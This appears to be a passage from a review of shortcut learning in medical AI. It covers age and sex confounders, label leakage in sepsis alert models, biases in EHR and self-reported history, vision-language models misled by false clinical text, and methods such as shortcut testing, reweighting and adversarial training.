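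A different hip-fracture model, built by Gale and colleagues in Australia, scored 0.99 both before and after matching. It first located the hip joint and then examined it at a much higher resolution, and its training data had more fractures. The Australian data had fewer variables to match on, so the test was less strict, but the result suggests that a network can learn to recognize the fracture itself when the images and labels allow it.

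Badgeley and colleagues also combined the New York X-rays with the covariates. Adding the patient variables raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.86, and adding the hospital variables as well raised it to 0.91. But the hospital variables alone reached 0.89, and adding the X-ray to them made no difference.

The study also found that doctors who use a model that reads only the image may count the same evidence twice. If the model has picked up signs of a recent fall and doubled the odds of a fracture, a doctor who knows about the fall may double them again. The study simulated this with Naive Bayes, which treats every piece of evidence as independent. Combining the X-ray model's output with the patient variables in this way gave an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The difference is small, but AUROC measures only ranking, and double counting can distort the estimated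 risks much more than the ranking.

### Easy inputs and hard signals

A network may rely on an easily learned covariate more than it should, even when the data also contain a real sign of disease. It can use age, a single number, almost immediately, but it may need many rounds of training to learn a pattern in the 30,000 numbers of an ECG.

The case-control example shows how this could hold back the learning of the signal. During training, each person affects the weights in proportion to the model's error on them. At first the model gives everyone a probability of 0.5, so the error is 0.5 for all 2,000 people. Once it has learned age, it gives old people 0.8 and young people 0.2. The error falls to 0.2 for the 1,600 people who fit the pattern and rises to 0.8 for the 400 who don't, the young cases and the old controls. The average error falls to 0.32, and half of what remains comes from those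 400 people. The network may memorise chance details of their ECGs instead of learning signs of the disease.

With enough data and training, a simple model would avoid this and reach the best weights for both inputs, whichever it learned first. Those weights would still be wrong for the clinic, because the odds ratio of 16 is specific to the training data. But experiments suggest that neural networks often rely on easy inputs even more than the training data justify.

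*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) used artificial data to vary separately how well a feature predicted the answer and how easily a network could extract it. Deep networks relied more on easily extracted features than the statistically best solution did, sometimes favouring them over features that predicted the answer better.

The two properties can also reinforce each other. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the network learned a shortcut more easily as the shortcut's correlation with the true answer increased. If the same is true of medical covariates, recruiting older cases and younger controls would make age both more predictive and quicker to learn. But in a test with photographs of birds, one shortcut influenced the network even though the network learned it more slowly than the correct answer, so speed does not fully explain a shortcut's influence.

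Researchers have seen similar effects in networks with two kinds of input. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) proposed that such networks come to rely mainly on whichever input they can learn from fastest, and found a strong imbalance across several datasets. *Modality Competition* (2022) proved for a simplified network that training on two inputs together can give worse results than training on the better one alone. *SiMO* (2026) reports that an object detection system did worse with laser scans and a second type of sensor than with laser scans alone.

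The damage can be hard to undo. *Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026) studied networks that detect defects from colour images and depth measurements. One input suppressed the other, although a network trained on the suppressed input alone worked well. Blurring the images early in training also reduced accuracy, and longer training did not restore it.

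Most of this evidence comes from pairs of rich inputs, such as images and depth maps, which differ much less in size than an ECG and a patient's age. *Demographic-aware fine-grained visual recognition of pediatric wrist pathologies* (2025) is a closer medical example. It combined children's wrist X-rays with age and sex, which were hidden from the network during part of the training. The paper warns that hiding them too little could lead the network to overfit to shortcuts based on age and sex.

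A network might also underuse a helpful covariate, such as a past diagnosis. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) argues that an ECG can overwhelm the facts in a patient's record because it contains much more data and so has more influence on the weights during training. Which input the network relies on more probably depends on its design, the amount of data and how clearly the disease shows in the ECG.

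## What do clinical history and lifestyle answers carry besides disease?

Unlike age, a past diagnosis is in the record only if the patient saw a doctor, the doctor considered the disease and someone entered a code for it. A medical record therefore describes what clinicians suspected and did as well as what the patient has, and a model can learn from either. Similarly, answers about smoking, drinking and symptoms depend on what people remember and are willing to say.

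### Treatment can hide a risk

The best-known example comes from the 1990s, when researchers in the United States trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. Rich Caruana and colleagues explained in a 2015 paper on interpretable models that the pattern was real. Doctors knew these patients were in danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The most accurate model was a neural network, but the team decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see.

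Suppose pneumonia kills 15% of patients with asthma and 10% of other patients under ordinary care, and intensive care cuts the risk by two thirds. If everyone with asthma goes to intensive care, 5% of them die, and a model trained on these outcomes will associate asthma with half the usual risk. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would send home people whose risk without intensive care is 15%. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospital would not reveal the error, because those with asthma had intensive care too.

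Treatment can also influence who is recorded as having a disease. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* gives an example from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Albumin costs more than the alternative, salt solutions, so patients who receive it are more likely to have a billing code for sepsis. Among patients given salt solutions, only the most severe cases have the code. A diagnostic model trained to predict these codes would partly learn to recognise expensive treatment.

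### The decision to order a test

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared what a laboratory test found with when the doctor ordered it. They used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to predict who would be alive about three years later. For the white blood cell count, a normal result at an unusual time was often a worse sign than an abnormal result at an ordinary one:

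| Normal result | Survived | Abnormal result | Survived (low count) | Survived (high count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test at 4 am | 85.4% | Test at 4 pm | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| Test on a Sunday | 87.8% | Test on a Wednesday | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the last test | 78.9% | At least a year after the last test | 97.4% | 95.3% |

Doctors rarely order this test at night, at weekends or twice in one day unless they think the patient is ill. The mere presence of an order was associated with survival for 233 of 272 kinds of test, after adjusting for age, sex and race. Orders were associated with a higher risk of death for 211 of these tests and a lower risk for the other 22, which included tests typical of routine check-ups. The timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the 174 tests compared. But survival over three years depends on general health,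 so the result would probably matter more in diagnosing the particular disease a test is for.

Agniel and colleagues argue that these patterns are informative and that models can make good use of them. That holds while the hospital's routine stays the same. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* notes that hospitals often take blood in the early morning so that results are ready for the doctors' rounds. If a hospital moved its rounds, a 4 am test would mean something different even if the patients were the same. The same review describes a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients. Researchers first attributed it to the body clock, but later work traced at least part of it to more frequent testing of sicker patients.

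Images carry traces of these decisions too. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, trained a simple model on each patient's birth year and sex and the direction from which staff took the chest X-ray. Without the image, the model detected five conditions with AUROCs from 0.60 for pneumonia to 0.77 for an enlarged heart. When patients are too ill to stand, staff often X-ray them from the front, so the direction probably reveals something about how sick they are. The study did not separate the effect of direction from that of age and sex. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) found that X-ray models' performance was related to the probability of disease estimated from patients' discharge summaries, but it did not identify what in the images was responsible.

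### Sepsis alerts that come after the doctor

Label leakage occurs when a model's inputs contain information that exists only because someone has already suspected or diagnosed the disease. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked for it in a widely used commercial model from Epic, which makes record software for hospitals. The model calculates a risk score every 20 minutes, and its inputs include whether the patient has received antibiotics. The researchers examined 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis, and changed only the period from which they took the scores:

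| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A sign of treatment meant an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model therefore seemed useful mainly when doctors had already begun to act.

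Leakage explains only part of the drop. Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell between the last two periods, from 0.60 to 0.51. That drop of 0.09 presumably reflects how hard it is to detect sepsis early. The Epic model's AUROC fell by 0.15, so the extra 0.06 is a better estimate than the full 0.15 of how much the model gained from doctors' decisions during that time.

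The scoring method may also have lowered both results, because the researchers represented each stay by its highest score. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria five hours after admission, while patients without it typically stayed for 86 hours. If the highest score for each patient without sepsis came from the whole stay, these patients had many more chances of a high score, which could push even a random model below 0.5.

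An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations had published evidence that the model helped patients in hospitals with different workflows. This could be true even if the Michigan results are right, because an alert that repeats one doctor's suspicion might still bring a nurse or a second doctor to the bedside sooner.

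### Using only what is known at the time

The usual protection against leakage is to give the model only information that would be in the record when it makes the prediction. A sepsis study of more than 2.3 million children's emergency visits did this by using data from the first four hours to predict sepsis within the next two days. The models reached an AUROC of at least 0.9, according to a summary by Belfer. One input was the urgency rating that staff assign when a child arrives. The rule allows this input because the rating exists before the prediction, but a model could still do well partly by repeating the staff's judgement. Comparing the full model with one that used only the rating would show how much the other inputs added.

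The rule also requires a clear start time for the disease. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases of sepsis. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the standard definition. A model given data up to the official onset can still use several hours of data shaped by doctors' suspicions. Ending the data at the first order, as Kamran and colleagues did, is stricter, but a doctor may worry about a patient for some time before ordering anything.

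Dates in the record can also mislead. Agniel and colleagues point out that a diabetes code gives the date a doctor diagnosed the disease, not the date it began. University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that useful data may enter the record too late for clinicians to act on them. If a database records a test result at the time the blood was drawn, a model trained on it could use the result an hour or more before a hospital would have it.

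The rule also doesn't solve the asthma problem, because a patient's asthma is usually known long before pneumonia. The misleading effect comes from the care that follows.

### When a history field is empty

Developers often turn medical history into a list of yes-or-no inputs and treat a missing code as "no". *Biases Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records for Patients with Complete Data* examined the records of 12 million patients at seven health systems. Only 35.0% had any recorded diagnosis, compared with 90.9% of those with at least one recorded medication. Many of the patients without a diagnosis must have been ill at some point but received care elsewhere or went without it.

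Suppose 20% of people have diabetes, whether or not they see a doctor regularly. The disease appears in the records of 90% of people with diabetes who get regular care, but only 40% of those who don't. Among people with no diabetes code, about 2% of those with regular care have the disease, compared with 13% of those without regular care. A model that treats a missing code as "no diabetes" therefore underestimates the risk for the people who get the least care. Gaps can also differ between racial groups, for example when clinicians record family history less fully for some of them.

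Leaving out patients with thin records does not solve the problem, because sicker patients have fuller records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 people who had an anaesthetic. The severely ill had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as the healthy, and medication orders on 6.85 times as many. A model trained only on patients with full records would therefore learn from an unusually sick population.

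Another option is to add a third value, "unknown". This stops the model from treating a missing answer as a sign of health, but it also lets the model learn which patients have unknown values, which again reflects their care. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* faced this problem with 39 blood measurements that doctors rarely order all at once. It used a separate model to fill in the missing values. The prediction model could still partly detect which values had been missing, so the study included control analyses to measure how much that contributed.

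*Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues, 2011) compared automatically extracted data on pneumonia patients with a manually checked version. The two broadly agreed, but errors in a minority of cases substantially changed the calculated death rate.

### Asking the patient

Smoking, alcohol and exercise usually enter the record as the patient's own answers. People forget, understate how much they drink and overstate how much they exercise. Their answers also depend on who will hear or read them. A teenager may deny smoking in front of a parent, and a patient may tell a nurse about heavy drinking but leave it off an insurance form. Where an illness such as tuberculosis carries a stigma, people have a reason to hide that they have had it. A laboratory can check for recent smoking by measuring cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, but most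 records contain only the patient's answer.

If sick and healthy people misreport equally often, their answers become a weaker predictor of disease. Suppose 30% of people smoke, and a disease affects 10% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers, which gives an odds ratio of 5.4. If a quarter of smokers, sick or healthy, say they don't smoke, the odds ratio between people who report smoking and people who don't falls to 3.9.

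The error is more dangerous when it depends on the diagnosis. Suppose the researchers ask people who already know whether they have the disease. The sick smokers all admit to smoking, perhaps because their doctors have asked repeatedly, while a quarter of the healthy smokers still deny it. The odds ratio in the data rises to 8.0. In a screening clinic, where nobody knows the diagnosis yet, it would fall back to 3.9, so a model trained on the first group would give the answer far too much weight.

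Symptoms are also self-reported, and in the British COVID-19 recordings they were closely tied to how people had been recruited. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *SympCoughNet*, used these recordings to train a network on coughs and a list of 14 possible answers about symptoms. The answers determined how strongly the network weighted each feature of the sound. The results came from a random split of the data:

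| Inputs | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Cough | 75.2% | 0.813 |
| Symptoms (a separate small network) | 81.8% | not reported |
| Cough and symptoms | 89.3% | 0.947 |
| Cough and random symptoms | 69.9% | 0.739 |

Predictions from symptoms alone were more accurate than predictions from the cough alone, and adding random symptoms made the network less accurate than leaving symptoms out. Wrong answers from real patients could therefore reduce accuracy, although few people would answer at random.

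Much of the combined network's success came from distinguishing people with symptoms from people without them. Its AUROC was 0.722 among people who reported a fever and 0.637 among those who had lost their sense of taste. The network that Coppock and colleagues tested similarly lost accuracy on people matched for symptoms.

Lin and colleagues suggest using the sound of the cough to correct mistakes in patients' answers. Their network predicted the answers with an average accuracy of 85%. Accuracy was highest for diarrhoea (96%) and abdominal pain (95%), but few participants had these symptoms, so a program that always answered "no" would also score well on them. The network was 63% accurate at predicting whether the person had a cough at all.

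### History as text

Developers can now give a model the patient's history as ordinary text instead of separate fields. In *CLIC*, Lucafó, Silva and colleagues (2026) turned facts about the patient and the recording into sentences and gave them to an ECG classifier, which improved its diagnoses. Sentences from a fixed template improved results consistently, while richer descriptions written by a language model were only competitive.

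Clinical history can greatly improve a model's accuracy on image cases. *A Comparative Assessment of ChatGPT, Gemini, and DeepSeek Accuracy* used 138 picture cases from a medical textbook's online quiz. Adding a brief history raised accuracy from 51% to 80% for ChatGPT, from 40% to 72% for Gemini and from 30% to 75% for DeepSeek. Without a test on the history alone, we can't tell how much the pictures still contributed. But DeepSeek was the weakest with pictures and gained the most, which suggests that many of its correct answers relied largely on the text. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, clinical context substantially improved accuracy across seven models, but it also often turned right answers into wrong ones.

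Doctors benefit from history too. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) cites reviews and experiments in which clinical information affected how accurately and confidently radiologists read images, and in which wrong or missing information could make their readings worse. Withholding history from a model as a precaution would therefore remove useful information. A model that receives history needs to keep using the image when the text is wrong.

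Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, tested this with 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them normal and half showing one of five conditions. The models had to say whether each was abnormal, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. In one test, the researchers kept the X-ray and replaced its text with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis:

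| Input | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray and its own text | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Text alone | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| X-ray alone | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| X-ray and text from an opposite patient | 0.18 | 0.17 |

In the last test, GPT-5 scored almost exactly the 0.17 it would have scored if it had ignored the X-ray completely. However, the paper describes the text as clinical history in some places and as a radiology report in others. A report may state what the X-ray shows, so the models may have been partly copying the answer.

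Lee and colleagues separated the two. A radiologist took 240 chest X-rays and rewrote three kinds of text so that each pointed to a particular wrong finding. The clinical indication, which gives the reason for the X-ray, is the closest to ordinary history. The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and counted only the X-rays that a model had identified correctly without any text. The averages were:

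| Text added | Became wrong after false text | Of these, gave the false finding | Became wrong after genuine text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical indication | 45.6% | 64.2% | 31.3% |
| Report on an earlier X-ray | 60.9% | 64.7% | 28.1% |
| Preliminary note on the current X-ray | 78.1% | 85.3% | 13.3% |

The 45.6% figure overstates the effect of a false history, because a genuine one also made 31.3% of the correct answers wrong. Some of those answers must have been lucky guesses, since there were 12 options and the models identified only 8% to 36% of the X-rays from the image alone. A better measure is the share of correct answers that changed to the specific finding suggested by the false indication, which was roughly three in ten. Only 17.6% of the errors made after adding another patient's X-ray or a misplaced arrow matched the false finding, compared with 74.6% for misleading text.

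Following the text can be reasonable. If GPT-5 is right 83% of the time from text and 67% from the X-ray, and the errors are independent, then the text will be right in about 71% of the cases where they disagree. A model that reads images poorly should rely on the history, but it should also detect when the two conflict, which older models rarely did. In *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025), Claude 3.5 detected the most mismatches between image and clinical text, at 35.0%, while GPT-4o detected 8.8%.

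Telling a model to favor the image over the text helps only with some wordings. Restrepo and colleagues found that telling models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference, and Lee and colleagues found the same with GPT-5.5. But when Lee and colleagues explicitly told GPT-5.5 to prefer the image if the context disagreed with it, a false preliminary note turned 41.1% of its correct answers wrong, down from 76.7%. They did not check whether this instruction also made the model ignore useful history.

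All these experiments with false text used X-rays. ECG printouts allow a similar shortcut because they often include printed measurements. *Teaching multimodal LLMs to comprehend 12-lead electrocardiographic images* describes a case in which GPT-4o based its report of a leftward tilt in the heart's electrical axis on the printed number, without analysing the trace.

The wording of a true history can also change the diagnosis. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) gave 11 language models the same clinical facts in different voices. In the clinical version of one case, a patient with frontotemporal dementia had "no hallucinations", and eight models chose Pick's disease, a form of that dementia. When the patient instead said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", eight models chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations. Larger models were more accurate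 overall, but the study did not detect a smaller wording effect in them. Models reasoned better when they first restated the patient's account as a clinician would. Putting the account into a fixed schema closed the gap as well, but it lowered accuracy by 7.1 points.

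## How can shortcut use be detected and reduced?

Researchers often first suspect a shortcut when a model is less accurate for one group of patients, or when patients' age, sex or race can be predicted from its internal features, but neither finding proves that the model uses one. A demographics-only baseline or a matched test set can show how much of the accuracy age might explain. To learn whether a particular model relies on age, and whether this does harm, researchers have to change something, such as the training, the inputs or the hospital, and see how the errors change.

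### Innocent explanations

A disease may be harder to detect in some patients than in others. *Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision* (2026) reports that its network was less accurate in older patients for most conditions. The paper attributes this to conduction delays and atrial fibrillation, which are more common in older people and can hide subtler signs of disease. A network that used no information about age would have the same problem. However, the trend is less consistent than the paper suggests. The AUROC was higher in patients aged 50 to 64 than in those under 50 for four of the five published measures, and lower only for a widened aorta.

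A network's features can also reveal age because they reveal the disease. Suppose a disease affects 5% of young patients and 20% of old ones, and a clinic sees equal numbers of each. If a perfect model outputs only "yes" or "no", 80% of the patients with a "yes" are old, so the output contains some information about age even though the model has used only the disease. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) make this argument about medical images in general in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*

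An experiment with chest X-rays suggests that the amount of demographic information recoverable from a network's features is an unreliable guide to shortcut use. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained one network on data in which nearly all the women had fluid around the lungs and nearly all the men did not, and another on balanced data. A simple classifier could recover sex from the first network's features with an AUROC of 0.924 and from the second's with 0.909. Yet on a balanced test set, the first network was much less accurate than the second for its worst-served group. With a different network design, the two AUROCs were further apart, at 0.877 and 0.758, so the measure can sometimes be informative.

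The same seems to hold for privacy. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) found that chest X-ray networks encoded sex very strongly, in one case almost perfectly. But within a network, how strongly a patient's demographics were encoded barely predicted how vulnerable that patient was to a privacy leak.

### Shortcut testing

Brown and colleagues test for shortcuts by training many versions of a model that differ in how strongly they encode age. Each version has a shared network with two outputs, one for the disease and one for age. Training adjusts the shared network based on the errors of both outputs, but they first multiply the adjustments from the age output by a chosen number. A positive number makes the network encode age more strongly, while a negative number reverses the adjustments, so the network learns features from which age is harder to predict. With zero, the shared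 network learns only from the disease output, as in an ordinary model.

They trained five networks with each of 25 such numbers, 125 in total. They then froze each network and trained a new output to estimate age from its features. A smaller error means the features contain more information about age. For chest X-rays, a network trained only to estimate age was wrong by 6.4 years on average, and guessing the average age was wrong by 13.6. The ordinary diagnostic models were wrong by about 11 to 12 years.

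Brown and colleagues next measured fairness by fitting one curve to show how sensitivity changed with age and another for the false alarm rate, then averaging the steepness of the two. A result of zero means that neither rate rises or falls steadily with age. Finally, they calculated the correlation between age information and unfairness across the networks, excluding those with an AUROC below 0.8. The exclusion matters because a network that detects nothing can easily err equally often at every age.

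In the table below, a positive correlation means that networks with more information about the attribute were less fair.

| Diagnosis | Attribute | Training data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs | Age | Original | 0.22 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Age | Age gap exaggerated | 0.67 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Age | Age gap removed | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Enlarged heart | Race | Original | 0.47 |
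| Acne | Age | Original | 0.18 (not significant) |

The test detected the shortcut that the researchers had created by exaggerating the age gap, and detected no shortcut after they removed the gap. For an enlarged heart, removing the shortcut by reducing information about race made some networks fairer than the ordinary model and left them just as accurate.

The acne model missed far more acne in older patients. Age seemed a likely shortcut, because the model encoded it strongly and patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. But changing the amount of age information did not consistently change this gap. Brown and colleagues suggest that the model may have seen too few older patients with acne, or that acne may look different in them. The evidence against a shortcut is not strong, however, because the correlation of 0.18 (p = 0.07) is only slightly below the 0.22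 that counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data.

Shortcut testing detects a shortcut but doesn't measure how much harm it does. It needs patients' recorded ages, enough patients in every group to measure error rates, and networks that vary widely in how much age information they encode. A negative multiplier may also weaken signs of disease that accompany age, so a change in fairness doesn't always come from age alone.

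### Changing the stated age

If a model takes age or sex as an input, a much easier test is to run the same ECG through it twice, changing only the stated age, and compare the results. The studies that gave random symptoms to a cough model and another patient's text to chest X-ray models used the same idea.

The test can reveal the exaggerated age effect in the earlier example of hospital cases and screening controls, where old age multiplied the odds of disease by 16 in the training data but by only 2.1 in the clinic. If changing the stated age from young to old multiplies the model's predicted odds by about 16, researchers can compare that figure with survey data on the disease and see that it is far too high, without needing any patients from the clinic.

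A change in the result may be correct. For example, a good model should treat an ST elevation of 1.7 mm as more worrying when the stated sex is female.

An unchanged output does not prove that the model avoids shortcuts either. A model can ignore the stated age because it has already inferred age from the ECG, which stays the same in both runs. The altered input may also be unlike anything in the training data, such as a 30-year-old with the ECG of an 85-year-old, so the model's response may be a poor guide to how it handles real patients. Parikh and colleagues raise a related difficulty about what such a comparison means. A patient of a different sex would usually have a heart of a different size and position, so the ECG would differ too, and the result depends on what the researcher holds fixed.

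### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can also put a strong association into the training data and see whether a model learns it. Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, did this with brain MRI scans of people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy people. They first confirmed that networks could tell men from women and Black from White people by their scans. They then built training sets in which most people with Alzheimer's were of one sex and most healthy people were of the other. The test sets had the opposite pattern, so a network that relied on sex to predict the disease would do badly. For comparison, they trained other networks on data with the same proportion of people with Alzheimer's, but kept the mix of sexes unchanged between training and testing.

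The networks trained on the biased data did significantly worse, especially at recognising Alzheimer's. Accuracy generally rose for the combinations of sex and diagnosis that were common in training and fell for the rare ones, as would be expected if the networks were using sex as a shortcut. The drop was smaller when the researchers biased the data by race instead of sex, but that collection included scans from only 85 Black people, so they could not create an equally strong imbalance.

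This experiment shows that a network can learn the shortcut when the training data contain it, but not that a network trained on ordinary data has done so. The planted association was much stronger than most natural ones, and the test sets reversed it completely, so the drop is close to a worst case.

### Attribution maps

An attribution map colours the parts of an image or signal that most influenced a network's output. It works well for a visible shortcut such as a chest tube, but brain scans are harder because nobody can see which parts reveal sex. In the MRI study, Achara and colleagues therefore ranked the brain regions by their importance to each network. They then compared the changes in ranking after biased training with the differences in ranking found in a network trained to recognise sex.

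The two sets of differences had correlations of 0.59 to 0.85 in the sex experiments, and 0.32 and 0.08 in the race experiment. These figures overstate the relationship because the researchers subtracted the same baseline ranking from both sides, which would tend to give a correlation of about 0.5 even if all three rankings were unrelated. A permutation test that allowed for this found a significant result in three of the six cases, including the race result of 0.08, which is hard to interpret.

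The later method from Achara and colleagues adjusts both rankings for the baseline. On chest X-rays, the biased networks' adjusted rankings correlated at 0.76 to 0.92 with those of networks trained to recognise sex. The correlations fell towards zero as the researchers added more men with fluid around the lungs and more women without it. The method still needs images that line up and a balanced model as the baseline. A correlation between maps also can't prove that a network relies on sex.

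Location would probably be even less informative for an ECG. If a map highlights the QRS complex, the network could be detecting damaged heart muscle or the patient's sex, because both change the same part of the trace.

### Balancing the training data

The most direct remedy is to remove the misleading association before training. Brown and colleagues did this by balancing their X-ray data, which made error rates almost equal across ages without lowering the AUROC.

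Reweighting keeps all the patients but makes some count more than others. In the example of hospital cases and screening controls, the team could weight its 2,000 people to resemble the clinic, where 45% of patients are old people without the disease. Each of the 200 old controls would then count as 4.5 people, and each of the 800 old cases as one eighth of a person. This would reduce the odds ratio for age from 16 to the correct 2.1. Balancing the ages completely would reduce it to 1, and the model could then no longer use age as a risk factor, even though it is a real one.

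Weighting makes the estimates less precise. Those 200 people would carry 45% of the total weight, and by the usual formula the weighted data would give only as much precision as about 770 equally weighted people. Weights also can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. If the old people in the screening programme were fitter than old people at the clinic, counting each of them 4.5 times would increase the effect of this difference.

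### Subtracting the confounder

Another common method is confounder regression. For each measurement, researchers fit a straight line that predicts it from the confounder, such as age, and subtract the prediction. What remains should have no linear relationship with age. But *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2022) found that this can add information about the confounder to the data instead of removing it.

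Suppose a yes-or-no ECG finding is recorded as 1 or 0, and the confounder is depression. The finding is present in 30% of people with depression and 28% of people without it. Subtracting each group's average changes the values to 0.70 and −0.30 for people with depression, and 0.72 and −0.28 for everyone else. Both groups now average zero, but a person can still tell from the decimals who has depression, and so can a decision tree, because it splits data at exact thresholds.

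Hamdan and colleagues showed this with two yes-or-no features from resting ECGs in a public heart dataset. As an extreme test, they treated the diagnosis itself as the confounder and subtracted its effect from the features. This should have left the model with no useful information, but a decision tree's AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.99.

Subtracting the effects of realistic confounders can also raise a model's measured performance. In one study, a random forest used 6,016 speech measurements from 126 people to detect attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), with an AUROC of 0.71. The AUROC rose to 0.86 after the researchers subtracted the effects of age, sex, education and a depression score, and to 0.91 when they subtracted only the effect of the depression score.

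To find out why, they shuffled the speech measurements between people, which destroyed any information about ADHD, and then subtracted the effect of depression again. The AUROC was still 0.84. The model must have been detecting depression, which was strongly associated with ADHD in these people.

Subtracting the outcome itself improved the scores of each type of nonlinear model on five to eight of ten benchmark datasets. Linear models are probably safer because they can't easily exploit such tiny differences. Hamdan and colleagues recommend treating any improvement after confounder removal as a warning and repeating the analysis with shuffled data. They know of no check that can completely rule out leakage.

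### Hiding age and sex in the signal

Deleting a covariate from the inputs, as the developers of some risk calculators have done with race, does not remove the information about it in the signal. Adversarial training tries to remove that information too. It penalises the network for features that allow a second output to predict age or sex, using the negative multiplier from shortcut testing to reduce shortcut use.

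Adversarial training often reduces shortcut use but doesn't eliminate it. On the X-rays with the exaggerated age gap, it roughly halved the strength of the relationship between age and error rates, while slightly lowering AUROC. *FairHealth* (2026) describes an ECG classifier that flagged one sex only 0.23 times as often as the other. Adversarial training raised this ratio to 0.71, with an AUROC of 0.847. The paper treats 0.80 as the minimum for fairness, but a ratio near 1 is a sensible goal only if the disease is about equally common in men and women.

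Some researchers use similar methods to protect privacy when hospitals share ECGs. *Challenges of identification and anonymity in time-continuous data from medical environments* reviews one called PrivECG, which alters the recording to hide the patient's sex. PrivECG reduced the accuracy of a sex classifier from 88% to 69%, and a stronger version reduced it to 53%. It does not hide age, and its developers tested the protection against only one type of network.

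HospiMedica International's *Privacy-Preserving AI Protects Sensitive Information in ECG Data* (2026) describes an encoder from the University of Kansas that suppresses several demographic attributes but can still predict death within five years. Age is one of the best predictors of death. Either the ECG contains a lot of age-independent information about risk, or some information about age has survived the suppression.

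Chen and Seita measured how much information survives their own method, TIBECG. It passes a single-lead ECG through a network with limited time resolution, then rebuilds a recording that should receive the same nine diagnostic scores as the original. The table shows the typical result across the 12 leads when TIBECG had to keep at least 95% of the diagnostic performance.

| What the recipient sees | AUROC for sex | Average error for age |
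|---|---|---|
| Original ECG | 0.792 | 11.1 years |
| ECG altered by TIBECG | 0.744 | 12.0 years |
| Nine diagnostic scores, no ECG | 0.673 | 13.9 years |

The last row matters most for shortcuts because it shows that sex and age can be partly inferred even from the diagnostic scores, so no method could hide both completely without changing the scores. The other two rows show that most of the recoverable information about sex remained after the alteration, and the researchers warn that a stronger attack might recover more. These privacy results do not show whether the diagnoses became fairer.

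### Teaching a model about age

Some developers take the opposite approach and train the network to predict age and sex. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic-Aware Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining for Equitable Rare Cardiac Diagnosis*, first trained a network to fill in missing pieces of ECGs and predict the patient's age, sex and heart rate. They then trained it on about 900,000 recordings to recognise 116 types of ECG finding. AUROC, sensitivity and specificity were 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points higher for men. Specificity was only 78% for children under ten, compared with more than 90% for patients aged 10 to 90.

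Huang and colleagues say that predicting these attributes guides the network towards features that do not depend on demographics. The training seems more likely to do the reverse, because it rewards the network for encoding age and sex accurately. That might still help the network interpret an ECG correctly for each patient. The finished model has a small gap between men and women, but only a comparison with the same model trained without the prediction task could show whether the task reduced that gap.

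A developer can also train a model with a covariate and then average over it when making predictions. The model calculates the patient's risk at every possible age, and the developer weights each result by the share of clinic patients who are that age:

averaged risk = sum over ages of (risk given the signal and that age × share of patients of that age)

In the earlier example of a clinic with equal numbers of 45- and 75-year-olds, the same ECG finding meant a risk of 9% for the younger patients and 36% for the older ones. Averaging across the two ages gives everyone with the finding a risk of about 22%. The stated age no longer affects the result, but the estimate is wrong for both groups.

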